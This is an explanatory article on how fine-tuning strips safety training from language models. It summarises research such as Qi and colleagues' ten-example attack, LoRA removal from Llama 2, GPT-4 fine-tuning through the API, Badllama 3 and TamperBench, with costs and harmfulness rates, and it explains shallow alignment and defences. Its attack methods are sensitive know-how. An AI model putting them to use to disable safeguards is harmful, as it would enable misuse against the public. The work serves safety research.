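# How fine-tuning removes safety training, and who is responsible for making it last

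## Safety training, fine-tuning and the ways models are released

Companies use safety training to teach a language model to refuse or avoid harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples. Businesses use it to adapt a model to a house style, a technical field or a single task. It can also weaken or remove the refusals that safety training put in place, intentionally or not. How easily this happens and who can prevent it depend a good deal on whether the company runs the model as a service or releases it as a file that anyone can download.

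### From raw text to refusals

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the learned numbers inside the function, of which the largest models have trillions. Developers set these weights mainly through pretraining, in which they run trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. That includes harmful knowledge if the training text contains it.

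A pretrained model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Developers train it further to make it useful. In instruction tuning, people write sample requests with good answers, and training makes those answers more likely. Some samples pair a harmful request with a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare different answers to the same request, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and an algorithm adjusts the original model's weights to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe these as the two most common techniques at the time. They also mention Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written list of principles, providing much of the feedback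 that people would otherwise give.

A refusal is an answer that declines the request, usually in a stock phrase and sometimes with a reason. The model generates it the same way as any other answer. After safety training, when a request looks harmful, the model is much more likely to begin with the opening words of a refusal than with those of a compliant answer. No separate component inspects the request first, unless the developer has added one outside the model.

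### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights, θ, and searches for a change, Δθ, that makes a chosen set of answers more probable. Qi and colleagues write each training example as three pieces of text: a system prompt *s* (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), a user's message *u*, and the target answer *a*. For *m* examples, the search tries to minimise this quantity, the loss:

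$$L(\Delta\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model with the changed weights assigns to the target answer, given the prompt and the message. An example adds about 0.1 to the loss if *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 if *p* is 0.01, so the search can reduce the loss most on the answers that the model was least likely to give. An answer usually has many tokens, and its probability is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens.

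Nobody can solve for the best Δθ directly with billions of weights, so the trainer adjusts them in small steps. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The trainer normally computes each step from a batch, a small group of examples, because using the whole dataset every time would be slow. An epoch is one pass through all the examples. With 1,000 examples in batches of 50, an epoch takes 20 steps.

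Low-rank fine-tuning saves most of the memory and storage that full fine-tuning would need. It freezes the original weights and learns a correction for each large table of weights, made from two much thinner tables. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a correction of rank 10 has 20,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

The fine-tuning loss measures only how well the model predicts the new target answers. No term in it rewards the model for continuing to refuse what it refused before, so a weight change that lowers the loss may preserve the refusals or damage them, and a trainer who watches only the loss will not see the difference. Developers minimise the same loss when they first install refusals through instruction tuning, with refusals as the target answers. Qi and colleagues saw no reason to assume that fine-tuning would change a model only in the ways its user wanted. Their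 experiments supported this doubt, since ten examples were enough to remove most refusals from a commercial model.

### Who controls a model after release

Companies give access to their models in four main ways. These differ in who can change the weights, who runs the external safeguards (filters, monitors and account checks outside the weights), and who can withdraw access.

| Form of access | Who controls the training | Who controls the filters | Who can withdraw the model |
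|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The company | The company | The company |
| API, through which a customer's software sends requests | The company | The company; customers can add their own | The company |
| Fine-tuning API | The company runs it, on data that the customer chooses | The company, for both the training data and the finished model | The company |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once copies exist |

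A fine-tuning API splits control of a model between the company and the customer. In the arrangement that Qi and colleagues studied, the customer uploads a dataset, the company trains the model on it in a private environment, and the customer gets a new address to send requests to but never sees the weights. The company can inspect the data, test the result and close the account, but the customer's examples still alter the model. OpenAI is now winding down its fine-tuning API. According to a customer notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, and OpenAI will keep their fine-tuned models running until it retires the underlying base model. The choice of models had already narrowed. A customer in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, counted only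 the GPT-4.1 family and the small reasoning model o4-mini. Microsoft (2026) also offered training of o4-mini on its cloud service in April.

Withdrawal is where downloadable weights differ most from the rest. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model; outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, it gave up that option. The model had more than three million downloads a month on the hosting site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI could do nothing about copies already on other people's machines. (Later sections take up what this irreversibility meant for release policy.)

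A model can move from one row of the table to another. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API in October 2026, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted on October 23 that the company had promised the weights by November 4. During those twelve days, Moonshot could monitor how people used the model and could still withdraw it. An open-weight model may also reach many users through a hosting company that adds its own filters. Those filters protect the host's service but don't affect anyone who downloads the weights and runs them privately.

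### What a safeguard can act on

A safeguard can change how a model responds to dangerous questions, limit the dangerous information and abilities it has, or act through the systems around it. Refusal training changes the model's responses but leaves most of the information needed for a full answer in the weights. To limit the information and abilities themselves, a developer can keep dangerous material out of the pretraining text or try to remove an ability afterwards, in the hope that the model would provide little dangerous help even without refusals. The systems around the model include filters on requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, and checks on who the customer is.

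The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* groups safeguards on a model's willingness and knowledge together as "model-based" defences, since a user cannot easily separate either from the model. It contrasts them with "scaffolding" that a developer ships alongside the weights and with procedures such as audits and staged release. But willingness and knowledge need separate treatment when considering how long a safeguard lasts, because a user can remove a refusal by changing how the model responds but has to supply any knowledge the model never learned.

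Two Chinese releases of 2026 show the difference between limiting what a model can do and training it to refuse. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working software exploits and deliberately reduced it, as Maier (2026) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* from the company's launch post. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, relied more on refusal training and surrounding systems for GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights on safety grounds. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), it also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Screening and monitoring can work on Z.ai's own service, but someone who runs the weights on their own hardware can leave them out, and then only the training remains.

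Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. The researchers work at Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai. They compared a model that anyone can download with a service that has external safeguards around it, so the results fairly show what an attacker would face in each case but are weaker evidence about whether Z.ai trained its model worse.

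### Accidental and deliberate tampering

Tampering here means any change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens its safeguards, whether intentionally or not. Qi and colleagues give an accidental example, in which a company fine-tunes a model as a study aid for high-school students. The company trusts the original safety training, takes no precautions of its own, and ends up with a chatbot that will answer harmful questions far outside its subject. The damage is easy to miss because the chatbot may do its intended job better than before.

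Deliberate tampering is common too. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Many people also tamper with models for harmless reasons. A security tester, for example, may want a model that will discuss malware.

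Careless and determined users call for different defences. A careless user isn't trying to get round safeguards and will usually leave a bundled filter switched on, which is why the UK AI Security Institute still sees value in shipping filters that anyone could disable. A determined user chooses training data to suit their purpose, tries again after a failure and deletes the filter. A safeguard's survival through ordinary commercial fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that it would survive an attack.

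### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models are now only months behind closed ones. If they were years behind, the loss of their refusals would matter less, because defenders would already have dealt with the same abilities in closed models for a long time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight models on December 3, 2026 and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched their scores on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed models had reached 368 by December 3. Raschka adds that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so open-weight models could be further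 behind the strongest systems in existence.

The lag looks greater in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March and 162 for GPT-5.5 from April. The best closed models scored 171 in October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

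Other measurements put the figure elsewhere:

- In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. The higher one comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where the institute had fewer tests and trusts the comparison less.
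- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, matched that model's overall ability to a closed model six months older and its cyber ability to one only four months older, so that cyber was the smaller gap.
- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability over the first part of 2026.
- A comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, which may flatter the open models.

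The estimates differ partly because they use different end dates. The UK institute compared release dates, while Barry counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 had been out for some weeks. Raschka's figure for Kimi was 64 days on the day its weights came out and rose to 93 four weeks later only because no better open model had appeared. Most of the recent results fall between three and seven months, and none supports a gap of years.

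The UK AI Security Institute treats this interval as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Those abilities are also cheap to use. One attempt at the institute's simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight but got less far. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working exploits for six releases of the browser at roughly $1,000 each.

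## How little fine-tuning it takes to remove refusals

Most later work on removing refusals builds on experiments that Qi and colleagues published in October 2023. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with seven billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. Both companies had put a lot of work into safety training, and at the start of the main experiment the two models gave fully harmful answers to fewer than 2% of the test requests.

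### The test and the judge

The test had 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. Qi and colleagues took the categories from the two companies' usage policies. Some are grave, such as malware and child abuse content. Others, such as personal financial advice and political campaigning, break the companies' rules, but most people wouldn't consider them dangerous. They left out legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions because the original models already complied with most of those requests.

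GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored each answer using the usage policy, the request and a written scale from 1 (the tested model declined the request or steered away from it) to 5 (it did everything the user asked). The harmfulness rate is the share of requests whose answers scored 5.

To check GPT-4's judgments, four of the researchers scored 400 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the researchers and GPT-4 was 0.79 on whether an answer was harmful, but only 0.54 on its exact score from 1 to 5. A difference of a few percentage points between two harmfulness rates therefore means little, but the changes that fine-tuning produced were much larger.

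### Ten examples, five steps

For the main attack, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. None of these requests appeared in the test.

| Model | Harmfulness rate before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

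In the smallest run on Llama, all ten examples fitted into one batch, so training for five epochs updated the weights only five times. Those five updates raised the share of fully harmful answers from almost zero to half. The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Safety training for such models, by comparison, uses thousands or millions of examples.

Ten examples are too few to teach a model the answers to 330 different requests. The models generalised, and began to comply with kinds of request that were not in the training data. Going from 50 examples to 100 made no real difference to Llama, which suggests that the attack was already close to its maximum effect.

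A second attack used ten examples that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to put obedience to the user first. None of the filters the researchers tried flagged these examples. (The section on fine-tuning APIs covers what this means for screening customers' data.) Repeating the examples mattered more than in the first attack. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 0% to 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten. Llama's rate reached 72.1% after five.

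### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned both models as an ordinary customer might, for one epoch on Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. The starting rates differ from those in the table because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers kept the same before and after training. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 4.5% to 23.9% and Llama's from 0.6% to 12.1%. When they trained Llama to answer questions about images, its rate rose from 0% to 18.8%.

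Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca for longer didn't raise its harmfulness rate, which was 27.3% after three epochs and 23.0% after five. The rate probably fell because overfitting had made the model worse at answering requests, including harmful ones. Llama generally lost more of its refusals when the researchers used a higher learning rate and smaller batches than Meta's guidelines recommend.

The damage was also uneven. Across both models and all the datasets, refusals were consistently among the weakest for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. A company that checked its new chatbot with a few violent or hateful prompts might well see nothing wrong. The measured size of an accidental loss also depends heavily on which requests the tester uses. On AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the Alpaca-trained Llama complied with only 5.2%, about a third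 of its rate on the 330 requests. The model trained on 100 harmful examples complied with 95.6% of AdvBench, so the attack shows up clearly on either test.

Accidental loss of refusals is a different problem from attack, because the customer wants to keep them. Testing refusals after training, and warning the customer if the score has dropped, would solve much of it. An attacker would use the same test to confirm that the attack had worked. Screening the training data might catch a crude attack, but it doesn't prevent accidental loss, because a dataset like Alpaca contains nothing harmful to flag. The risk from accidents depends on how much a typical fine-tuning run damages the model, since a great many businesses fine-tune a few times each. The worst result is the relevant measure for attacks, since an attacker can keep trying.

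A mostly harmless dataset can still contain a small share of bad examples that nobody noticed. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tested the effect of such examples on Gemma 3, a small open-weight model that takes both text and images. They fine-tuned it on pictures of faces with racially stereotyped answers, then asked it about unrelated pictures. Another model scored its answers from 0 to 100 for what they call misalignment, meaning harmful or prejudiced behaviour in general. The original model scored 1.4. The score rose to 39 when 10% of the training examples were harmful and to 71 when all of them were, so the first 10% accounted for more than half of the increase. The fully harmful version scored only 41 on questions without pictures, so a developer who tested it with text alone would have underestimated the problem. These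 scores cannot be compared with the figures from 2023, because they are not refusal rates and they take the worst of three answers to each question.

### The other early removals

Four other groups reported similar results within about a month, on larger models and with different measures.

*Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covered the most models, eight from five organisations. The fine-tuning used 100 harmful examples and took about an hour on a graphics processor (GPU). The 200 test questions came from three categories left out of the training data. The models gave improper answers to between 0% and 25.5% of these questions before fine-tuning, and to at least 98% afterwards. For Llama-2-13B-Chat, 50 examples were enough to raise the rate to 93%, and 500 raised it to 100%. All the training was in English, yet the fine-tuned Llama answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese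 and 92.5% in French.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used low-rank fine-tuning on a single GPU to remove refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, then the most capable open-weight model. The original model refused 744 of their 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned one refused 5. It also lost most of its refusals on requests to reproduce copyrighted text, a category that their training data did not cover. Fine-tuning was much more thorough than a simple prompting trick, which left the unmodified Llama 2 models still refusing between 35% and 55% of AdvBench requests. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, reported the same kind of removal from the 13-billion-weight version.

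The remaining study, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023), fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. GPT-4 was no harder to change than weaker models, although the researchers thought people might expect the strongest model to be. They used 340 examples, with answers written by a weaker, uncensored model. Most of their estimated cost was for writing the requests. The training itself came to about $63, a guess based on OpenAI's other prices because the company had not yet set one for GPT-4.

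| Study | Model | Data and cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models | 100 examples, one GPU-hour | 0% to 25.5% improper answers | 98% to 99.5% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200, one GPU | 95% refused | 0.6% refused |
| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Under $200 | Meta's safety training in place | Safety training "effectively" undone |
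| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 examples, under $245 | 6.8% harmful answers | 94.9% |

The studies measured success differently, so their percentages are not exactly comparable. Zhan and colleagues counted partly harmful answers as successes and tested only 59 requests, so their 94.9% is 56 requests and the original GPT-4's 6.8% is four, one of which was for tax advice. Lermen and colleagues detected refusals mainly by searching for stock phrases, and a human reader checked the main test. Phrase searches can misclassify both refusals and compliant answers. Qi and colleagues found one answer that contained no refusal phrase but argued against the falsehood the user had asked for, and another that gave full instructions for a cyberattack and then added that such attacks are illegal. For GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on Alpaca, the compliance rate was 44.6% by phrase search and 31.8% when GPT-4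 judged the answers. The methods largely agree when a model complies with nearly every request, and the results of all these studies are close to that level except in the accidental cases.

Removing safety training soon became even cheaper. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), it took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. With standard methods, it took five minutes and less than $0.50 for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3, and 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-weight version. Newer methods cut the time to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger one. The result fits in a file of under 100 megabytes that anybody can add to their own copy of the model. Most users can therefore avoid even this small expense by downloading a file that someone else has trained.

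### TamperBench

The early studies each chose their own data, settings and scoring, so it is hard to say whether one model resists tampering better than another. When an attack has little effect, the model might be resistant or the attack might be badly chosen. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test. It first appeared in February, and an extended version followed for a conference in August.

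They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights. Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had specially trained to resist tampering or attack. Each model went through nine kinds of tampering:

- two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data, one changing all the weights and one low-rank;
- the same two on harmful data;
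- harmful fine-tuning in several languages;
- three forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful training examples with the sort of tricks that people use in prompts;
- one method that leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal activity while it runs.

For each pairing of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues used an automatic search to try 40 settings. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score by no more than a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam in academic and professional subjects. This is close to what a patient attacker would do to get a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable.

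They scored harm with StrongREJECT, which gives a refusal 0. For any other answer, a judge model rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, and these ratings are converted to a score between 0 and 1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct shows how the parts combine. Averaged over the malicious attacks, it refused 10% of requests, and its ratings were 4.82 and 4.75. That gives roughly

$$0.90 \times \frac{(4.82-1)+(4.75-1)}{8} \approx 0.85$$

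which matches the average that they report for it. A score of 0.85 therefore means a model that almost always answers, in detail.

Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its most effective attack. Among the models of 7 to 8 billion weights without special defences, these worst-case scores ran from 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. It averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain harmful fine-tuning and 0.81 for its low-rank version, so an attacker gains little from the more elaborate method. The five specially trained models scored in the same range as the rest or not far below it (the section on training models to resist tampering compares the defences).

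Harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals less than malicious fine-tuning did, as it had in 2023. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two harmless kinds and 0.85 after the malicious ones. The 0.35 comes from the worst acceptable setting out of 40, so a customer who fine-tuned once with sensible settings should usually get a lower score.

Tampering accounts for only part of the final score. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering, so it had much less safety to lose than the Llama models. The scores also depend on the judge. With a second judge, a small model trained to imitate the first, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average under malicious attack was 0.76. The broad comparisons between model families were the same with both judges.

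### What post-training leaves behind

Hossain and colleagues included both base models, which have only been through pretraining, and versions that have also been through post-training, which covers instruction tuning and safety training. If safety training made a lasting change to the weights, a post-trained model should resist tampering better than a base model that never learned to refuse.

The Qwen3 family provides a little evidence of this. After malicious tampering, the post-trained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.76 and refused 15% of requests, while its base version averaged 0.84 and refused 9%. At 8 billion parameters, the refusal rates differed by only one percentage point. The post-trained model's slightly lower score at that size came mostly from less specific and less convincing answers.

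Llama 3 showed the opposite pattern. At 8 billion weights, the base and post-trained models both refused 10% of requests after tampering, and the post-trained one gave slightly better answers. At 1 billion weights, the post-trained model refused 12% of requests, compared with 20% for the base model, and its answers were clearly more specific. Post-training had made Llama better at following instructions, including harmful ones after tampering. Nobody has yet shown why the two families differ, and Qwen's developers have not published the details of their safety training. In both families, though, tampering removed most of what safety training had added.

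Larger models don't appear to resist any better. In smaller trials with 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, while the 8-billion-weight models from the same families had reached 0.81 and 0.83, respectively. Even these larger models are much smaller than the leading open-weight models of late 2026, and TamperBench has not covered GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its results give no reason to expect those models to resist, but they aren't direct evidence about them either.

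### Whether the harmful answers are any good

A model may agree to a dangerous request and then give a useless answer. If this usually happens, a high harmfulness rate shows willingness to comply more than danger. Qi and colleagues concede that their measure detects inappropriate content without accounting for how much harm an answer could do. A 5 for unlicensed financial advice therefore counts the same as a 5 for working malware. They say that judging how realistic and serious the harms are would take experts from many fields.

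The researchers checked that the tampered models still worked. An answer already had to carry out the request to score a 5, so gibberish could not earn one. On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation that a judge model marks out of 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00 before tampering and 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples. Training on the harmless Alpaca data instead lowered its score to 6.68, so in this case the attack damaged the model's general ability less than the ordinary dataset did. On a set of legal tasks, the tampered model was worse at yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but better at open-ended ones. When asked for ten court cases relevant to a copyright question, it cited real ones, whereas the original model had made some up.

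The other early studies also found that fine-tuning had little effect on ability. Yang and colleagues ran six ability tests on each of their eight models, and no model's average fell by more than one point. On MMLU, the predecessor of the exam that TamperBench uses, Lermen and colleagues' 70-billion-weight Llama went from 0.62 to 0.63, and Zhan and colleagues' GPT-4 went from 0.820 to 0.813. Two human raters also read the answers of Yang's tampered Llama-2-13B and put 76% in the highest of five categories of harm and another 18% in the next.

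GPT-4's answers after fine-tuning are perhaps more telling than the exam scores. Its training answers came from a weaker model that handled some of the harder requests poorly. Yet the fine-tuned GPT-4 gave detailed answers on weapons topics where, according to Zhan and colleagues, open models of the time struggled. It could not have learned this from the examples, so the knowledge must already have been in its weights. Of 16 especially difficult requests, the fine-tuned model answered 10 at once and the other 6 only after some preliminary conversation. The original GPT-4 kept refusing those 6.

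TamperBench shows that the objection is sometimes right. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on lost ability and looked for the highest harm score, full fine-tuning took Qwen3-8B from 59% on MMLU-Pro to 18%. The damaged model still got a high harm score from the judge, but it would be a poor assistant for any purpose. The limit exists to exclude such cases, and worst-case scores were still above 0.74 with it. Ability also explains why the smallest models looked safer. Under malicious attack, the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-weight one 0.84. They refused almost equally often, but the small model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

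None of this shows that a harmful answer is correct. A judge model can rate how detailed and plausible instructions are, but it cannot try them out, and a good score on a general exam is only indirect evidence that a model can describe a laboratory procedure correctly. In their 2023 study, Lermen and colleagues thought the models then available had limited potential for misuse, but expected this to change as models improved in fields such as cybersecurity. Correctness is also easiest to check in cybersecurity, because researchers can run an exploit to see whether it works. In Lee's 2026 tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for Firefox, so the ability now exists in open-weight models.

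## Why refusals are easy to remove

Researchers have proposed three kinds of explanation for why as few as ten examples can undo safety training. One, based on the model's answers, is that safety training mostly changes their opening words. Another, based on the model's internal activity, is that refusal depends on a small part of that activity. The third, based on the training process, is that new training overwrites old behaviour, or directly rewards the model for complying instead of refusing.

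These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things. If the opening words matter most, protecting them during fine-tuning should preserve refusals. If refusal depends on a compact internal signal, it should be possible to remove that signal without harming the model's other abilities. If the cause is ordinary forgetting, those abilities should suffer too. If the cause is a conflict between old and new training, some datasets should do far more damage than others.

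### The first few words

On the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested how much these openings alone reduce harmful answers. They supplied the first words of each answer to the base versions of both models, which had no safety training. The Llama base model normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had learned in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so safety training could get good results just by making those openings more likely.

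Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. For a request *x* and a harmful answer *h* with first token *h*₁, the answer's probability splits into two factors:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the probability of a complete harmful answer close to zero just by making the model very unlikely to start one. If such an answer does get started, the model can still be almost certain to finish it.

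To find out how far into an answer the effect of safety training reaches, the researchers compared each safety-trained model with its base version, one token at a time. They ran both models along the same harmful answers and at each position *k* calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

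Here *y*₍<*k*₎ is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*, and the sum covers every token *v* that could come next. The divergence is zero where both models give every token the same probability. Suppose there are only two possible continuations, and the base model gives the harmful one a probability of 0.9 and the refusal 0.1. The divergence is about 2.2 if safety training changes these to 0.01 and 0.99, but about 0.01 if it changes them to 0.85 and 0.15.

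For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write sample refusals don't write answers that begin with harmful instructions and then stop. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, hardly any harmful openings are left to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that because the later words of a refusal follow almost automatically from the earlier ones, the gradient acts mainly on the early tokens and leaves the model close to its base version after that.

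This helps explain why the attacks work so quickly. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama gave one 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples can have a similar effect, because the safety-trained model gives their opening tokens very low probabilities, so those tokens produce the largest losses and gradients. Fine-tuning Llama on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

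Harmless data may also weaken refusals by changing the opening tokens. Instruction tuning had made Llama very likely to open a helpful answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas many fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer. This mismatch produces large gradients on the opening tokens, and Qi and colleagues suggest that these disturb the refusal openings as well. Their explanation is consistent with how early harmfulness rose on a dataset of conversation summaries, where the rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

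#### Protecting the opening tokens

In the most direct test, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models with a loss that discouraged large departures from the original model's probabilities, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama's harmfulness rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary loss. Gemma's was 1.9%, compared with 81.6%.

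A weak constraint on every token barely helped Llama, leaving the rate at 86.2%. A strong constraint on every token kept the rate at 0.5% but also stopped the model from learning. After training on mathematics problems, it solved 2.1% of them, against 41.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting the early tokens therefore gave most of the safety while interfering much less with learning, as the shallow account predicts.

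The protected runs also began with very small updates, and without these the 4.6% became 29.1%. On the conversation summaries, starting with small updates while using the ordinary loss cut the harmfulness rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, nearly as low as the full method's 3.2%. Much of the accidental damage may therefore come from making large updates too early. A company that runs fine-tuning for customers could adopt either measure, but someone with their own copy of the weights can use the ordinary loss.

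Deeper safety training weakened the attack but did not stop it, which suggests that shallowness is only part of the problem. Qi and colleagues trained Llama to return to a refusal even after as many as 100 tokens of a harmful answer. After fine-tuning on the conversation summaries, this version had a harmfulness rate of 2.1%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still raised the rate to 55.2%, compared with 88.9% without the deeper training. The researchers had to add the deeper training to a finished model because Meta had not published its safety data. Building it in from the start might work better.

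How shallow the alignment is also depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that presenting the training examples in stages roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens across an answer, compared with a standard method. Much of the gain came between the 20th and 100th tokens, well past the opening. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes shallow alignment as typical of current models.

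### A direction inside the model

As a model processes text, each layer produces several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A direction is a fixed pattern across these numbers, in which some rise and others fall in set proportions. Multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in the direction and adding up the results shows how strongly the pattern is present. With only two numbers, a direction of (0.6, 0.8) and activations of (5, 10) give 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Many concepts, including sentiment and the language of a text, seem to correspond to directions.

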